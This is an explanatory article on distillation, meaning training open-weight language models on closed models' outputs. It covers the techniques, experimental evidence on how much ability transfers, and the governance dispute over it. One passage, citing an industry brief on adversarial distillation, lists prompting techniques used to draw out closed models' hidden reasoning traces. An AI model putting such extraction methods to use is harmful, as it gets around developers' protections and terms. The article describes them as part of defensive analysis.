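# Training open-weight AI models on the outputs of closed commercial models: how far it spreads capabilities, and the consequences for governance

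## How one AI model is trained on another's answers

The AI industry now uses "distillation" to mean training one language model on text that another has generated. The model that generates the text is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. Many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have used American companies' closed commercial models as teachers: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Researchers have trained models on other models' output for about a decade, mostly without controversy. The practice became a subject of proposed legislation in Washington in 2026, after Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had collected Claude's answers through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

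### Open-weight and closed models

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). To write, the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

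A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, see the probabilities it computes and train it further. The best-known examples come from Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A few developers also publish their training data and code, and call such models "fully open". The weights of a closed model stay on servers that its developer or a licensed host controls. Customers use it through an application or an API, a paid interface that lets programs send prompts and receive text.

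### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and text written by another model, the teacher, enters mostly at the later ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI pre-trained a fully open model with 32 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents. In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Mid-training repeats this process on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text, in this case 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and factual questions. The Olmo team also included worked reasoning at this stage to prepare the model for later training.

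At this point a model can continue documents but can't reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains to reproduce example answers token by token. The Olmo team then trained its model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checker or grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The run took about 56 days, including nine for post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

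### Distillation in the strict sense

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave "distillation" its original meaning, which was transferring what a large, slow network had learned to a small, fast one. They noticed that the probabilities the large network gave to wrong answers held information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance it gives to a carrot. The ratios between these small probabilities show how the large network generalises, and a bare label ("BMW") omits them.

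The difficulty is that the small probabilities are too close to zero to influence training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 8, 4 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At $T=4$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the ordering of the wrong answers becomes something the student can learn from. The student trains at the same raised temperature to match the teacher's whole distribution, with a small extra term for the correct label $c$ where it is known:

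$$\mathcal{L} = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \log p_i^{\text{student}} \;-\; \lambda \log p_c^{\text{student}}$$

The second term uses $T=1$ and a low weight $\lambda$. The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance, because raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the model's weights by a factor of about $T^2$.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large "teacher" network made 67 errors and a smaller "student" network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single number to correct the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other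 digits.

### Distillation from text alone

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to machine translation, and in doing so arrived at the form that now dominates. Their word-level version is Hinton's method applied at every position in a sentence: the student matches the teacher's probabilities over the entire vocabulary, token after token. Their sequence-level version has the teacher write out one complete translation $\hat{y}$ of each source text $x$, and trains the student on the result as if a person had written it:

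$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log p^{\text{student}}(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

This is the ordinary next-token loss of pre-training and SFT, applied to text generated by the teacher. Sequence-level training beat the word-level version on English to German, even though a single output may represent little of what the teacher could have written. In a German–English test, the teacher's top translation carried just 1.3% of its total probability. Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's most probable sentence, whereas developers today usually sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, points out that sampling leads to the same objective as matching the full distribution. Each sample gives noisy information about the teacher's probabilities, so many samples can partly make up for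 not having the probabilities themselves.

The term "distillation" is used for two different practices, which causes a good deal of confusion. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo developers, distinguishes the technical meaning, matching a teacher model's full output distribution, from the colloquial one, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. People who say that Chinese models distil from GPT or Claude are using the colloquial meaning.

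An ordinary API allows distillation only in the colloquial sense, training on another model's text, because it returns the tokens the model drew but not their probabilities. *SODA* (2026), which presents a method for distilling closed models, treats text-only access as the practical reality with GPT-5 and Claude. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, the technical form of distillation is "not actually possible" through an API. That form, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token, also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies usually don't. Training on plain text avoids this problem because the student's developer can split the text into tokens again.

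### From a question to a trained student

A developer might want to train a student model to solve problems like this one: *A shop sells pens in packs of 6 and packs of 10. What is the smallest number of packs that gives exactly 52 pens?* The answer is six packs, four of ten and two of six. Training the student with a teacher model's help takes roughly five steps. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of them and reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the process.

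The developer begins by choosing prompts, which can come from contest sites, forums and textbooks, or be written by a model. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, and found that one or two good sources produced better student models than a broad mixture. They then used small closed models to pick the harder questions. GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of the coding problems, and for mathematics and science they kept the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest answers. Such a filter would remove "what is 6 plus 10?" but might keep the pen problem. Lambert considers choosing prompts the hardest part of the work today. He puts the usual size of a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset at around a million prompts in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post under the name natolambert.

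Next the developer sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the answers. Guha and colleagues collected 16 answers to every question, because repeated sampling enlarges a dataset without new questions. For the pen problem, the teacher might first try five packs of ten, which is two pens short, then use four packs of ten and fill the remaining 12 with two packs of six. In another answer, it might set up the equation $6a + 10b = 52$. In a third, it might settle on one pack of ten and seven of six, which does make 52, and answer "eight".

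The third step is filtering. A program can compare each final number with a known solution and delete the answers that don't match. Where no solution exists, the developer can keep the majority answer or have another model judge. It is unclear how much filtering helps. Guha and colleagues tried several filters, found that none clearly beat keeping everything, and dropped the step. Lù and Reddy (2026) did gain from filtering in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*. Their teacher, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 3,000 tasks on websites, and they kept the 2,322 attempts that a judge had marked as successful. The kind of task may explain the difference, because a wrong solution in mathematics often consists mostly of sound steps, while a failed website session can consist mostly of wrong clicks.

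The fourth step is SFT. The developer joins each question to its answer and trains the student with the next-token loss. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), another study of reasoning data, describes the standard practice of leaving the question out of the loss, so that the student learns to write solutions and not problems. Suppose the training text reads "four packs of ten make 40, which leaves 12". After "leaves", the student may give "12" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.4. Training raises the probability of "12" and lowers the rest. It does the same for every other token in the solution, across a million solutions. This can take a modest amount of computing. Lù and Reddy trained a student with 9 billion weights in about 1,000 steps on four to eight chips.

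The last step, RL, drops the teacher's text. DeepSeek described the standard version in its report on its first reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The student writes 16 attempts at a problem, and a simple program checks each final answer. Every attempt then receives a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a correct answer to the pen problem earns $r=1$, a wrong one earns $r=0$, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about $+1.7$ and each wrong one about $-0.6$. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. The earlier SFT therefore matters to RL, because a student trained on a teacher's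 solutions succeeds occasionally and RL can reinforce those successes.

### Reasoning traces

The most valuable part of a teacher's reply is often the reasoning trace, the intermediate working that a model writes before its answer, including false starts and checks. In the pen problem, the answer "six" alone gives the student a single token to imitate, which it could just as well memorise. The trace gives it perhaps a hundred, including the useful step of backing off from five packs of ten when the remainder does not fit. In Lù and Reddy's data, reasoning made up more than half of the average reply, and removing it made the student measurably worse. Lambert goes further, arguing that such data would be very hard to train on at all without the teacher's reasoning.

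Student models also copy the length of their teachers' reasoning traces, whether or not that length is needed, according to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026).

Closed developers know that reasoning traces are valuable, and most now hide or summarise them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists ways around this in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation. A user can instruct the model to write out its reasoning beside the answer, submit a draft chain of reasoning and ask for corrections, or ask the model to grade an answer and explain the grade in full. Anthropic reports prompts that had Claude reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response. The resulting text is a new explanation that may differ from the hidden trace, but developers can still train a student model on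 it. They can also use an open-weight model as the teacher, since anyone who runs one gets its complete trace. According to Lambert's lecture, developers did this more often once closed APIs stopped returning traces. They may lose little by switching, since Guha and colleagues found that the open-weight QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several of the benchmarks.

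### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

SFT on a teacher's answers is off-policy training, because the student model trains on text it did not write. RL is usually on-policy, which means that the student trains on text it has just written. Thinking Machines compares the two to ways of learning chess. Off-policy training is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions that a novice seldom reaches. On-policy RL is like playing games without a coach and being told only who won.

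Errors compound when a student model trains only on another model's solutions, which is called off-policy training. A student trained on flawless solutions has no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and each mistake takes it further from anything in its training data. In his lecture, Lambert borrows a result from the theory of imitation learning. If the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the expected damage over a solution of $L$ steps can grow with $\epsilon L^2$ under off-policy training, but only with $\epsilon L$ when the student practises on its own attempts. He presents this as an analogy because language models do not meet the result's assumptions exactly, but it suggests why the difference matters more as tasks get longer.

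A developer cannot simply replace the student's solutions with a teacher's in the RL step. The update depends on which of the student's present habits lead to success, and another model's text is no evidence about that. DeepSeek's formula divides the student's current probability for each token by the probability the token had when a slightly older version of the student generated it, and it limits how far that ratio can count. This correction works while the two versions are nearly identical. With text from a closed model, the developer doesn't have the second probability. Generating attempts also uses most of the computing in RL, and as Lambert wrote in Interconnects, "it can't be generations from another model". Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, writes in a blog post that distilled text gives RL something to start from, while the large gains come from the student's own attempts.

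A model does not strictly need to be trained on a teacher's answers before reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with RL alone, and its score on the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek began training R1 with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

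### Teachers that score instead of writing

On-policy distillation combines the two kinds of training. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher, without writing anything, computes how probable it would have found each token. The score of a token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log p^{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p^{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student answers the pen problem like this: "Five packs of ten make 50. That leaves 2, so add one pack of six. Six packs." The reasoning is wrong, because it yields 56 pens, but the final number is right. A program that checks only the answer would reward the whole attempt. A good teacher would give a very low probability to the words that add the extra pack. If the student gave one of those tokens a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the token would score about $-4.1$. Tokens on which the two agree would score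 close to zero, so the training would mainly correct the mistaken step.

On-policy distillation can take much less computing than reinforcement learning (RL). Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen3, who raised a small model's AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 chip-hours of RL, and from 55.0% to 74.4% with 1,800 chip-hours of on-policy distillation.

The technique has also changed how companies organise post-training. In *MOPD*, a paper largely from the Chinese company Xiaomi, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) make several copies of one SFT model and train each with RL in a single field, such as mathematics or software engineering. These specialists then teach one general student, and each of the student's attempts goes to the specialist in that field. On a scale where 0 is the student before this training and 1 is the level of the specialists, the student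 reached 0.94, compared with 0.82 for ordinary SFT on the specialists' written answers. In software engineering, ordinary SFT closed only 65% of the gap. Xiaomi used the method for its open-weight MiMo-V2-Flash, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve in-house specialists in a similar way.

The developer held the weights of all these teachers. The method needs that kind of access because the teacher must return its probabilities for text that the student wrote. Ma and colleagues found it critical for stable training that the teachers and student descend from the same model. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method works only when teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has something new to teach.

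*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), by Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a partial workaround for closed teachers that needs only the text of their answers. The method trains a third model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that the discriminator mistakes for the teacher's. A student with 14 billion weights performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a test of everyday conversation graded by another GPT model. The result is weak evidence about hard reasoning, because conversation is a forgiving test in which sounding like the teacher counts for much.

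### Other work for a teacher

A closed model can help train a student model by inventing tasks or grading attempts, even if it writes none of the answers the student imitates. Lù and Reddy had Gemini 3 Pro explore six websites in the role of 250 imaginary users and propose tasks those users might want done, each with a hint about what success would look like. The same model then performed the tasks and used the hints to judge the results. In RL, when no single answer is correct, a model can replace the checking program by grading each attempt against a written list of criteria. Model judgements are attractive because they are cheaper than human ones. In his lecture, Lambert puts the price of one human judgement between two answers at $1 to $10 or more, and of one from a model at less than a cent.

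Anthropic says that the accounts it traced also used Claude to produce tasks for RL and to grade attempts. Lambert doubts that the grading mattered much, because there were few exchanges, model graders give noisy scores, and RL needs so many scores that the strongest closed models would be too expensive to use.

Much of the work is routine cleaning, sorting and reformatting of existing text. Sometimes the closed model is used only to train a smaller model, which then does this work. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of olmOCR, a small model that converts PDF files into clean text. A developer might use a GPT model to produce the first batch of examples, train the small converter on them, run it over millions of documents, and train a new model from scratch on the output. There is no agreement on whether that new model counts as distilled from GPT. Olmo 3 is a real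 example of the later steps, since its pre-training text includes scientific papers that olmOCR converted.

Generating synthetic data takes computing power, which developers can buy as needed through an API. The Olmo developers used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to generate synthetic data for a model whose training run took about 1.4 million chip-hours. Lambert, who reports the first figure in Interconnects, calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" and thinks it is especially attractive to Chinese developers, whose access to advanced chips is restricted.

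### Distillation within and between companies

Companies that object to others distilling their models also use distillation. Anthropic's announcement states that leading developers "routinely distill their own models" to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized model, outperformed the larger Claude Opus for a period, which Lambert attributes in good part to Anthropic distilling Opus into Sonnet. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it takes place within a company or under an open model's permissive licence, and as adversarial when it involves covert access and, often, a breach of the developer's terms. Plenty of work falls between those descriptions. For example, the Allen Institute, an American non-profit, openly built its Olmo models with text from a mixture of open and closed models. The training method is the same in all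 these cases, so the dispute is about whose outputs a developer used and how it obtained them.

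## How much ability passes from teacher to student in experiments

Experiments since early 2023 show that a student model can come close to its teacher in mathematics and programming if it starts from a strong base model and trains on the teacher's reasoning. It picks up much less of the teacher's factual knowledge, and little of any skill that the training prompts don't exercise. Earlier results had led many people in the industry to conclude that closed models would soon have no advantage. In early 2023, several academic groups trained LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, on text that OpenAI's models had written. The best-known results were Stanford's Alpaca and a chatbot called Vicuna, whose developers reported that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

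### The first imitations of ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the early claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

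Gudibande and colleagues also tested the students on benchmarks with checkable answers in general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and found little or no gain over their base models. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia, the larger LLaMA scored 20% before training and 15% after, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Starting from a larger base model improved the students' results, but adding more ChatGPT text did not.

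The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. One student explained a machine-learning algorithm in ChatGPT's format, with an overview paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the explanation was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors.

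Imitation worked better in a narrower experiment from the same study. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised the larger LLaMA's score from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. So few examples can't have supplied many of the facts in the test. More likely they taught the student to answer briefly from what it already knew, which helps because the test accepts only exact matches. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge from its pre-training. They concluded that imitating ChatGPT broadly would take either a much better base model or a dataset close to the scale of pre-training, which uses about a thousand times more text than they had.

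### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

By January 2025, open-weight base models had improved a great deal, and some teacher models wrote out long reasoning before answering. DeepSeek used its R1 model to generate 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It used supervised fine-tuning without subsequent reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the following percentages of problems the Qwen students solved on a single attempt. MATH contains competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems.

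| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

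The largest Qwen student kept between 87% and 97% of its teacher's score, depending on the test. The smallest kept 86% on MATH but only 26% on LiveCodeBench, so an easy test can miss most of what a small student failed to learn. A model with 1.5 billion weights beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics but lost to it in science and programming, though DeepSeek promoted it as outperforming the best closed models.

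At the top of the table, teacher and student are also closer in size than they look. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, about as many as the largest Qwen student has. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses these scores to estimate how much computing distillation saves, and points to their steady decline down the table. Its author would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

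Other properties of the student matter besides its size. The Llama student with 70 billion weights scored 70.0% on AIME, below the Qwen student with 32 billion, although it did slightly better in science. Both learned from the same teacher and the same examples, so the difference must come from what the base models had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from much weaker models, and the later work supports them on this point.

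### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A developer with a good base model could skip the teacher and let the model learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek tested this by running more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, using the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base. That model solved 47.0% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on R1's text. The student also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench, 7 on GPQA Diamond and less than 3 on MATH.

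RL did even worse on smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts with base models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful gains on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. RL did raise the score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics to 22.3%, which was above the 7.9% of Alibaba's own post-trained version but far below the 55.5% of the distilled model of the same size. A small model seems to need examples of long reasoning before it can produce long reasoning worth reinforcing.

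The comparison leaves out the cost of the RL that made R1 a good teacher. It also treats distillation and RL as alternatives, when most developers now use one after the other. DeepSeek wrote that adding RL could raise its students' scores substantially, and other developers soon confirmed it. Nvidia made AceReason by training R1's 7-billion-weight student further with RL. AceReason averaged 52.9% over twelve tests that Guha and colleagues ran, against 42.9% for the original student. Developers who start from a teacher's text can therefore exceed the scores in the table.

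In another respect, DeepSeek's results may overstate how much ability a student can gain from a closed model. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it could generate as many answers as it liked and had the teacher's full reasoning. A customer of a closed API pays for each answer, works under usage limits and usually sees only a summary of the reasoning.

### How much text a student needs, and of what kind

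Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of text. That is more than 25 times the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments, but a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

The OpenThoughts project offers the best evidence on the effect of data quantity, because Guha and colleagues kept the student's size at 7 billion weights across four datasets. The student solved 13% of AIME 2025 problems after training on the first dataset, which had about 17,000 examples. It solved 25% with 114,000 examples and 39% with a million. The fourth dataset was only slightly larger, at 1.2 million examples, but the score rose to 53%. Better questions and a different teacher probably account for most of the last gain.

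In controlled experiments by Guha and colleagues, scores in mathematics and programming rose fairly steadily as the number of training examples grew from 316 to 31,600, while scores in science rose less regularly. At a fixed size, a dataset with 16 answers to each of relatively few questions worked about as well as one with a single answer to each of many. The source of the questions mattered far more. When the same teacher answered equal numbers of programming questions from different collections, the best resulting dataset led to an average score 17 points above the worst. The number of tokens someone has drawn from a closed model is therefore a poor guide to how much ability they have gained from it.

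Comparisons between students from different laboratories need some care because groups can get different scores for the same model. Guha and colleagues report that their final model beat R1's 7-billion-weight student by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. But they measured R1's student at 33%, while DeepSeek measured it at 49%, and Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, measured it at 54% on their version of the test. Against DeepSeek's figure, the advantage would be less than 5 points. On AIME 2024, the three groups' scores for R1's student agree to within about 4 points, so the mathematics results are much easier to compare.

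### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best one

QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 in an experiment by Guha and colleagues, who had three open-weight models answer the same questions and trained a student on each set of answers. R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on an Indian engineering entrance examination. Yet QwQ-32B's students scored higher on average than R1's, by 1.9 points when the training questions were about programming and 2.6 when they were about mathematics. The third model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was a very poor teacher, and the student trained on its answers to programming questions solved almost no programming problems.

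Ettinger and colleagues met the same difficulty later in training. They trained Olmo 3 on about 2.3 million examples, with answers largely from QwQ-32B and R1. They then tried more supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a model that outscored their student by 5 points on AIME 2025 and 14 on LiveCodeBench, but the student got worse. They took this as a sign that the student had little more to gain from imitation.

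The Olmo team also paired each trace from Qwen3 32B with a much worse answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, and trained the student to prefer the better of the two. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 66.2% to 70.7%. RL then raised it to 72.5%, and a longer RL run to 78.1%, well above Qwen3 32B's 70.9%. A student can evidently surpass a model whose text it trained on, but this one needed more than imitation to do it.

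Lambert writes in his natolambert post that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches best. If that holds more widely, access to the newest closed model may help a student's developer less than that model's benchmark scores suggest. But the evidence comes from open-weight teachers and from students with 7 to 32 billion weights, and much larger students might make better use of a stronger teacher.

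One possible explanation is that a strong teacher can be too hard for a weak student to imitate. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this effect in models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, which they trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They used distillation in the strict sense, on the teacher's full probabilities, and applied it to pre-training. They measured each model by its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Their formula for the student's loss is

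$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The student's loss $L_S$ is the teacher's loss $L_T$ plus a shortfall. The last bracket makes the shortfall smaller as the student gets more weights ($N_S$) and more training tokens ($D_S$). The middle factor makes the shortfall larger as the teacher improves relative to $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments.

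A better teacher lowers the first term, the teacher's loss, but raises the second, the student's shortfall. If the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2 but the student's shortfall grows from 0.2 to 0.5, the student's loss rises from 2.6 to 2.7, and the better teacher has produced a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well the two models can learn and not simply on their sizes. The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, and the formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

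The same paper also examines when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training. A student learns more from a teacher than from ordinary text when its training budget is modest, but ordinary training catches up with enough text and computing. If a developer also has to train the teacher, and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is the better use of the computing. A developer who distils a closed model has the advantage that another company has already paid for the teacher.

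The law doesn't establish why QwQ-32B taught better than R1, because it describes full probabilities and next-token loss, whereas Guha and colleagues trained on plain text and counted solved problems. Familiarity may also have helped, since QwQ-32B and the student both came from the Qwen family. *TraceForge* (2026) offers some support for this. With the questions and answers held fixed, students trained on reasoning in the style of their own model family scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher, in two comparisons, than students trained on the teacher's own reasoning. It also reports leads of 21 and 35 points over training on text from Alibaba's Qwen-Max, but there the answers changed along with the reasoning, so the effect of style alone is hard to judge.

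### Closed teachers and hidden reasoning

Most of these experiments used open-weight teachers, but two studies tested how much returning only a summary of its reasoning protects a closed model. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as teachers for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, which they tested on mathematics problems. They found that a student could recover "nontrivial capability" from the summaries without any special technique. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, small students trained on closed models' summaries did about as well as students trained on full reasoning traces.

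These results weaken but don't remove the objection that DeepSeek's open teacher made distillation look too easy. The students had no more than about 3 billion parameters, and the teachers were not their companies' most capable models. A small student gains a lot from any orderly worked solution, but a large one that already reasons well would have to learn from the finer details of a reasoning trace, which a summary is more likely to omit.

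Less is known about tasks in which a model takes many actions, such as repairing software or using websites. Xiaomi's experiments suggest that training on a teacher's written answers transfers less ability in these tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text from its specialist models closed a smaller share of the gap between the student and the specialists in software engineering than it did overall. Those specialists were derived from the same model as the student. If similarity between teacher and student helps, text from another company's model would probably close even less of the gap.

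### Narrow skills and broad ones

The reasoning benchmarks in DeepSeek's table test only the skills its students were mainly meant to learn. Ettinger and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on both the largest Qwen student and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same base model.

| Test | Alibaba's version | Student of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 13.4 | 56.3 |
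| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

R1's student is far ahead in mathematics and programming, level on factual recall and far behind in conversation. It can't have inherited the last weakness from its teacher, since DeepSeek reports a score of 87.6 for R1 on AlpacaEval 2. Different groups measured the two scores, but a gap of 60 points is too large for differences in set-up to explain. Very little of R1's conversational ability reached the student, most likely because the training examples focused heavily on reasoning problems. Conversational ability does transfer when the prompts call for it, as Chi and colleagues showed with their student of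 GPT-5-Chat.

In one OpenThoughts experiment, Guha and colleagues trained their student only on mathematics problems, 31,600 in all. Its average score rose from about 46% to 59% in mathematics and from about 29% to 46% in science, but fell from about 17% to 12% in programming. The habit of working through a problem step by step seems to have carried over to physics and chemistry, but not to writing code.

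The Olmo team ran a similar test in the other direction. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added as many as 100,000 more from one other category at a time. Adding examples of following precise instructions raised the student's score on a test of that skill from 35.7% to 70.4% but did not change its mathematics score. A developer who wants broad ability from a teacher therefore has to write or collect prompts for each part of it. Gudibande and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023, when they found that imitation improved only the tasks that the data covered well.

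Factual knowledge seems the hardest thing to pass on through a few million answers, because each answer holds only a few facts. It may be possible at a larger scale. Qwen3 8B scored 85% on MMLU, compared with 78% for the smaller Olmo 3 model, and the Olmo team thinks this is mainly because Alibaba distilled Qwen3 8B from its largest model. Nobody outside Alibaba can check that explanation, and even if it is right, Alibaba owns the teacher and can use far more of its output than a customer could buy. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are also distilled from larger ones, often do worse on recall-heavy tests.

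### Whether the gains hold on new tests

A student might do well on a benchmark only because its developers tuned the training data to it, or because the teacher's answers covered the same problems. Guha and colleagues guarded against this by removing training examples that resembled test questions and by keeping four tests aside until they had finished designing the dataset. Training still produced large gains on three of those four tests. The student's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, from 2.0% to 42.7% on a university-run mathematics tournament, and from 16.3% to 51.7% on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

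All three tests pose the same kinds of problem as the training data. The fourth test was a multiple-choice selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. The score there fell from 12.7% to 10.2%, but this drop is weak evidence about transfer because the test was too hard for models of that size. None of the eight trained models in the comparison scored above 12.4%.

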